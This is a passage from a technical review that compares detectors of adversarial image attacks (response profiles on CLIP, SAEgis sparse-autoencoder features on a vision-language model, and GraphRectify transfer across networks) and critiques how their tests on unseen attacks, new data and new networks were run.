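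The PGD attacks used a budget of 0.04 (about ten grey levels) and 20 steps on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, and a budget of 0.03 and ten steps on STL-10. The unseen attacks were AutoAttack, C&W, MI-FGSM and Flow. MI-FGSM resembles PGD but uses momentum, and Flow shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their values directly. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three datasets and three versions of CLIP.

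| Test attack | Detector trained on the same attack | Detector trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| AutoAttack | 0.984 | 0.968 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.978 | 0.950 |
| C&W | 0.981 | 0.945 |
| Flow | 0.996 | 0.928 |

The detector learned something the attacks have in common. But the proportion of pairs in which a clean image outscores a Flow image rose from 0.4% to 7.2%, so the detector had also relied on features specific to PGD.

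These AUROCs understate how much detection would worsen in use. Vashagh and Razavi-Far report a true positive rate only for PGD, on CIFAR-10 with one version of CLIP. The rate was 92.85% at a false positive rate of 5%, with an AUROC of 0.987. If the detector's scores for clean and adversarial images followed normal distributions of equal width, that AUROC would give a true positive rate of about 93%, so the approximation works well here. For C&W on the same model, the PGD-trained detector had an AUROC of 0.904, which by the same calculation means it would catch only about 58% of attacks.

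The highest class probability, a much simpler score, had a higher AUROC than the PGD-trained detector in 10 of the 36 tests on unseen attacks, including eight of the 12 on Tiny-ImageNet. The response profile was most useful for detecting C&W attacks on CIFAR-10, where its AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.969, compared with 0.659 to 0.730 for the probability score.

The response-profile detector had a mean AUROC of 0.793 on CIFAR-10 and 0.838 on STL-10 under detector-aware attacks. Four detectors based on distances between image features had means between 0.648 and 0.752, each tested against attacks aimed at it.

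### Features from a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that converts a list of activations into a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. It then reconstructs the original activations from the few nonzero entries. Each position in the long list is a feature, and ideally responds to one recognisable pattern.

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses this method in SAEgis, a detector that protects Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model that can describe images. Each sparse autoencoder has 32,768 features, of which 64 are active at a time, and learns them from ordinary data without attacked images. The detector needs attacked images only to choose which features to watch.

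The model handles an image as a set of small pieces called tokens. For each feature, SAEgis computes

score = (highest activation on any token) × ln(1 + number of tokens on which the feature is active).

A feature that reaches 4 on a single token scores 4 × ln 2, or 2.77, the same as a feature that peaks at 2 and is active on three tokens (2 × ln 4). Because of the logarithm, a strong local response can count as much as a weaker, more widespread one. SAEgis averages each feature's score over 100 attacked images, subtracts its average over 800 clean images, and keeps the 256 features with the largest differences.

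To score a new image, SAEgis counts how many of those 256 features are active on each token and averages the counts. An image with four tokens and counts of 3, 5, 4 and 8 has a score of 5. The threshold is the score that 2% of a separate set of clean images exceed, so setting it requires no attacked images.

That set contains only 100 images, so two of them determine the threshold. The true false positive rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 7%, even for new images of the same kind. The paper describes the procedure as ensuring that at most 2% of clean samples are flagged, but that claim is too strong.

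The tests used three attacks, SSA-CWA, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, all designed to fool models the attacker can't inspect. None is plain PGD. The images came from NIPS17 (a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks), the training data of another vision-language model, LLaVA, and a medical collection. Each test had 100 clean and 100 attacked images. SAEgis worked best when it averaged the counts from three layers, two early in the vision part of the model and one in the part that passes visual information to the language model.

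With the same attack and the same kind of image throughout, this version caught 97.0% of attacks on average. The cross-domain tests took the features and threshold from one dataset and the test images from another. SAEgis still caught 96.2% of attacks, but it raised more false alarms. In the worst case, with features from medical images and test images from NIPS17, it caught all 100 FOA-Attack images with a precision of 81.9%, which implies about 22 false alarms on clean images.

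By the same calculation, SAEgis flagged about 8% of clean images on average in the cross-domain tests, four times its target. A comparison method that used ordinary activations instead of SAE features flagged about 47%. The sparse features therefore helped, but using SAEgis on a new kind of image still requires clean examples of that kind to reset the threshold.

In the cross-attack tests, SAEgis used features selected with SSA-CWA and detected 90% to 99% of images from the other two attacks. Its false alarm rate stayed near 2% because the clean images came from the same dataset as before. Detection depended heavily on which layer the features came from. Features from the connection to the language model, used alone, detected only 28% to 58% of attacked images, while those from the first vision layer detected 83% to 98%.

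The paper's explanation is that different attacks disturb fine textures in similar ways but shift the model's later activity differently. If so, the part of the signal that carries over best between attacks is the part closest to the pixels. SAEgis may therefore work partly by recognising faint noise, as the Fourier detectors do, so its success on new attacks is only weak evidence that it has found an effect on the model's reasoning that the attacks share.

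The choice of layers and of 256 features came from preliminary tests with FOA-Attack on NIPS17 and medical images, so FOA-Attack was also not a completely unseen attack. The paper reports no test with attacks designed to evade the detector.

### Moving a detector to another network

A detector that uses hidden-layer features depends on the network that produced them. Suppose clean images have average features of (1, 5) in one network, and attacks raise the first feature to 3. A detector might learn to flag any image whose first feature exceeds 2. If a second network held the same information in the opposite order, with clean averages of (5, 1), the detector would flag nearly every clean image. Often the two networks' layers have different numbers of features, so the detector can't run on the second network.

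*GraphRectify*, by the same two researchers as the response-profile detector, tries to keep most of a detector when the network changes. The original detector works in three steps:

1. At each of four depths in the network, condense the layer's output into a list of 128 numbers, called a node.
2. Measure how similar the four nodes are, and let similar nodes exchange information.
3. Compute a score from the updated nodes and their similarities.

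For a new network, GraphRectify keeps the last two steps unchanged and learns a new way to produce the nodes. It also learns a correction that makes them more like the nodes the detector expects:

corrected node = new node + 0.1 × tanh(R).

R is the output of a small network that receives the new network's node and the old network's node for the same image. Tanh lies between −1 and 1, so the correction changes each number by less than 0.1. One drawback is that the old network has to keep running beside its replacement.

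The researchers trained the detector on PGD images with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps. They transferred it between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 in both directions, and from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2, which has a different architecture. The datasets were CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN. All final tests used detector-aware attacks with a budget of 8/255.

GraphRectify had an average AUROC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network. Without the correction, the average was 0.819. The old detector, reused without adaptation, averaged 0.299, so it usually ranked clean images as more suspicious than attacked ones. This figure is partly an artefact, because the detector moved to MobileNetV2 received nodes from randomly initialised conversions.

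GraphRectify's gain over training from scratch was largest for MobileNetV2, where the AUROC rose from 0.781 to 0.850. The method was weakest with only 1% of the new network's training data, when reuse should matter most. Its average AUROC was then 0.764, compared with 0.789 for training from scratch. SVHN was an exception, with 0.903 for GraphRectify and 0.771 for training from scratch.

GraphRectify also had the advantage of more training. On CIFAR-10, both methods trained on the new network for five epochs of at most 20 batches, with 128 images per batch. A detector trained from scratch was therefore trained on at most 12,800 clean images, counting repeats, while the parts that GraphRectify reused had already been trained for ten epochs on the old network. The short training may be why the scratch detector did no better with all the CIFAR-10 training data (0.888) than with a tenth of it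 (0.916). Training it for longer might close some of the gap.

Detectors that use only the image avoid the problem of incompatible layers. In *AED-PADA*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained such a detector on attacks against a ResNet-18 and tested it on attacks against a VGG-16. Its accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 88.3% for a version trained on VGG-16 attacks. When tested on ResNet-18 attacks, the version trained on VGG-16 attacks was 91.6% accurate, compared with 94.7% for the one trained on ResNet-18 attacks. They could not run the LID and Mahalanobis detectors in this test because the two networks' features had different dimensions.

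*FeatureLens*, which also needs no access to the classifier, was between 97.8% and 99.75% accurate on attacks it had trained on, and between 86.2% and 99.6% accurate on other attacks.

### The three experiments compared

| | Response profiles | SAEgis | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | CIFAR-10, STL-10, Tiny-ImageNet | NIPS17, LLaVA, medical images | CIFAR-10, STL-10, SVHN |
| Attack used in training | PGD | SSA-CWA in the cross-attack tests | PGD |
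| Budget in training | 0.04 (0.03 on STL-10) | Not given | 8/255 |
| Steps in training | 20 (10 on STL-10) | Not given | 10 |
| Negatives | Clean test images | 100 clean test images | Clean test images |
| Main metric | AUROC | Share of attacks caught, with a 2% target for false alarms | AUROC |
| New attacks | 0.901 to 0.998 | 90% to 99% | No separate test |
| New kind of image | No test | 96.2%, with about 8% false alarms | No test |
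| New network | No test | No test | 0.877 |
| Detector-aware attacks | 0.793 (CIFAR-10), 0.838 (STL-10) | No test | 0.877 |

GraphRectify's two entries of 0.877 are the same result, because every test combined a new network with detector-aware attacks. That result isn't directly comparable with the range of 0.901 to 0.998 for response profiles, which was measured on fixed attacks. The SAEgis percentages depend on a threshold and can't be converted to AUROCs.

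Only GraphRectify reports evidence that the attacks worked. Classifier accuracy fell from 85.0% on clean images to 9.0% under attack. The other two papers don't report success rates, so failed attacks may have affected their results.

None of these tests used a very small budget. The SAEgis paper does not state its budget, but *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared SSA-CWA and M-Attack at 16/255. If the SAEgis tests used the same budget, it was twice the usual 8/255.

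### How different the unseen attacks are

An attack missing from a detector's training data can still produce images much like those in it. Peng and colleagues measured the similarity of ten attacks on CIFAR-10, all with a budget of 2/255. They trained a network to tell the attacks apart and then grouped those with similar features. When the attacked classifier was a ResNet-18, PGD fell into a group with FGSM, MI-FGSM and two related attacks, while C&W and DeepFool formed a separate group.

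With a VGG-16, PGD joined the basic iterative method in one group, while FGSM and MI-FGSM moved to another. The minimum-distance attacks, C&W and DeepFool, stayed together and were separate from PGD on both networks. The exact number of groups means little, because Peng and colleagues excluded the option of only two.

By this standard, two of the four unseen attacks used to test the response-profile detector were closely related to PGD. MI-FGSM used the same budget, step size and number of steps as PGD. AutoAttack's output is mostly APGD images when the classifier has no defence. On Tiny-ImageNet, the test replaced the standard AutoAttack with a 20-step iterative attack.

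The C&W attack in that experiment was also more like PGD than its name suggests. It had a confidence setting of 10, which normally means that the attack continues past the class boundary until the wrong class leads by 10 logits, making it about 22,000 times as probable as the correct one. The attack also used a fixed constant to balance the size of the change against success, instead of searching for the smallest change that works.

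Similarity to PGD doesn't fully explain the results. MI-FGSM was hardly easier to recognise than C&W on average, and for one version of CLIP on CIFAR-10 it was harder, with an AUROC of 0.924 compared with 0.969. Flow's design differs most from PGD's, so its average of 0.928 is the best evidence that the detector learned something general. But shifting pixels slightly blurs an image, and the detector might respond to the blur. Random shifts of the same size, which don't fool the classifier, would be a suitable control.

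*GraphRectify* tests whether detection carries over to a new network more than whether it carries over to new attacks. Its four test attacks include a C&W-style one, but that attack takes only its loss from C&W and uses the same L-infinity budget as the PGD training images. SAEgis was tested on two unseen attacks, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, but they selected almost exactly the same features at the first vision layer, so testing on both adds little evidence beyond testing on one.

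*NeuroTrace* divides attacks by what the attacker knows. A detector trained on attacks that use the network's gradients had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on three attacks that don't, including Square Attack. The two groups may still produce similar images, since Square Attack also works within a fixed L-infinity budget. The test was probably small, because the reported detection rates are all multiples of one thirtieth. *NeuroTrace* includes no detector-aware attacks.

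*Provable Adversarial Detection* shows how much detection rates can vary between unseen attacks. Its Mahalanobis baseline, trained on PGD and a one-step gradient attack, caught 85% of Square Attack images but only 51% of C&W images. The 2018 tests with detectors tuned on FGSM had shown a similar weakness. The paper's own detector avoided this weakness, catching 98% of the Square Attack images and 100% of the C&W images. On PGD images made by attacking a different network, the baseline's accuracy was only 56%, while the paper's detector reached 98%.

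Training on more varied attacks can help a detector recognise unseen ones. When Peng and colleagues trained their detector on FGSM, PGD and a third attack from the same group of attacks, its average accuracy on seven unseen attacks was 90.4%. Training it instead on one attack from each of three groups, including C&W, raised the average to 94.7%. All seven test attacks had an L-infinity limit, so the results don't show how the detector would handle an ordinary minimum-distance attack.

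The same detector, trained at 2/255, was 89.9% accurate at 1/255 and 95.2% at 8/255. The Mahalanobis detector was only 57.1% and 66.4% accurate, where guessing would give 50%.
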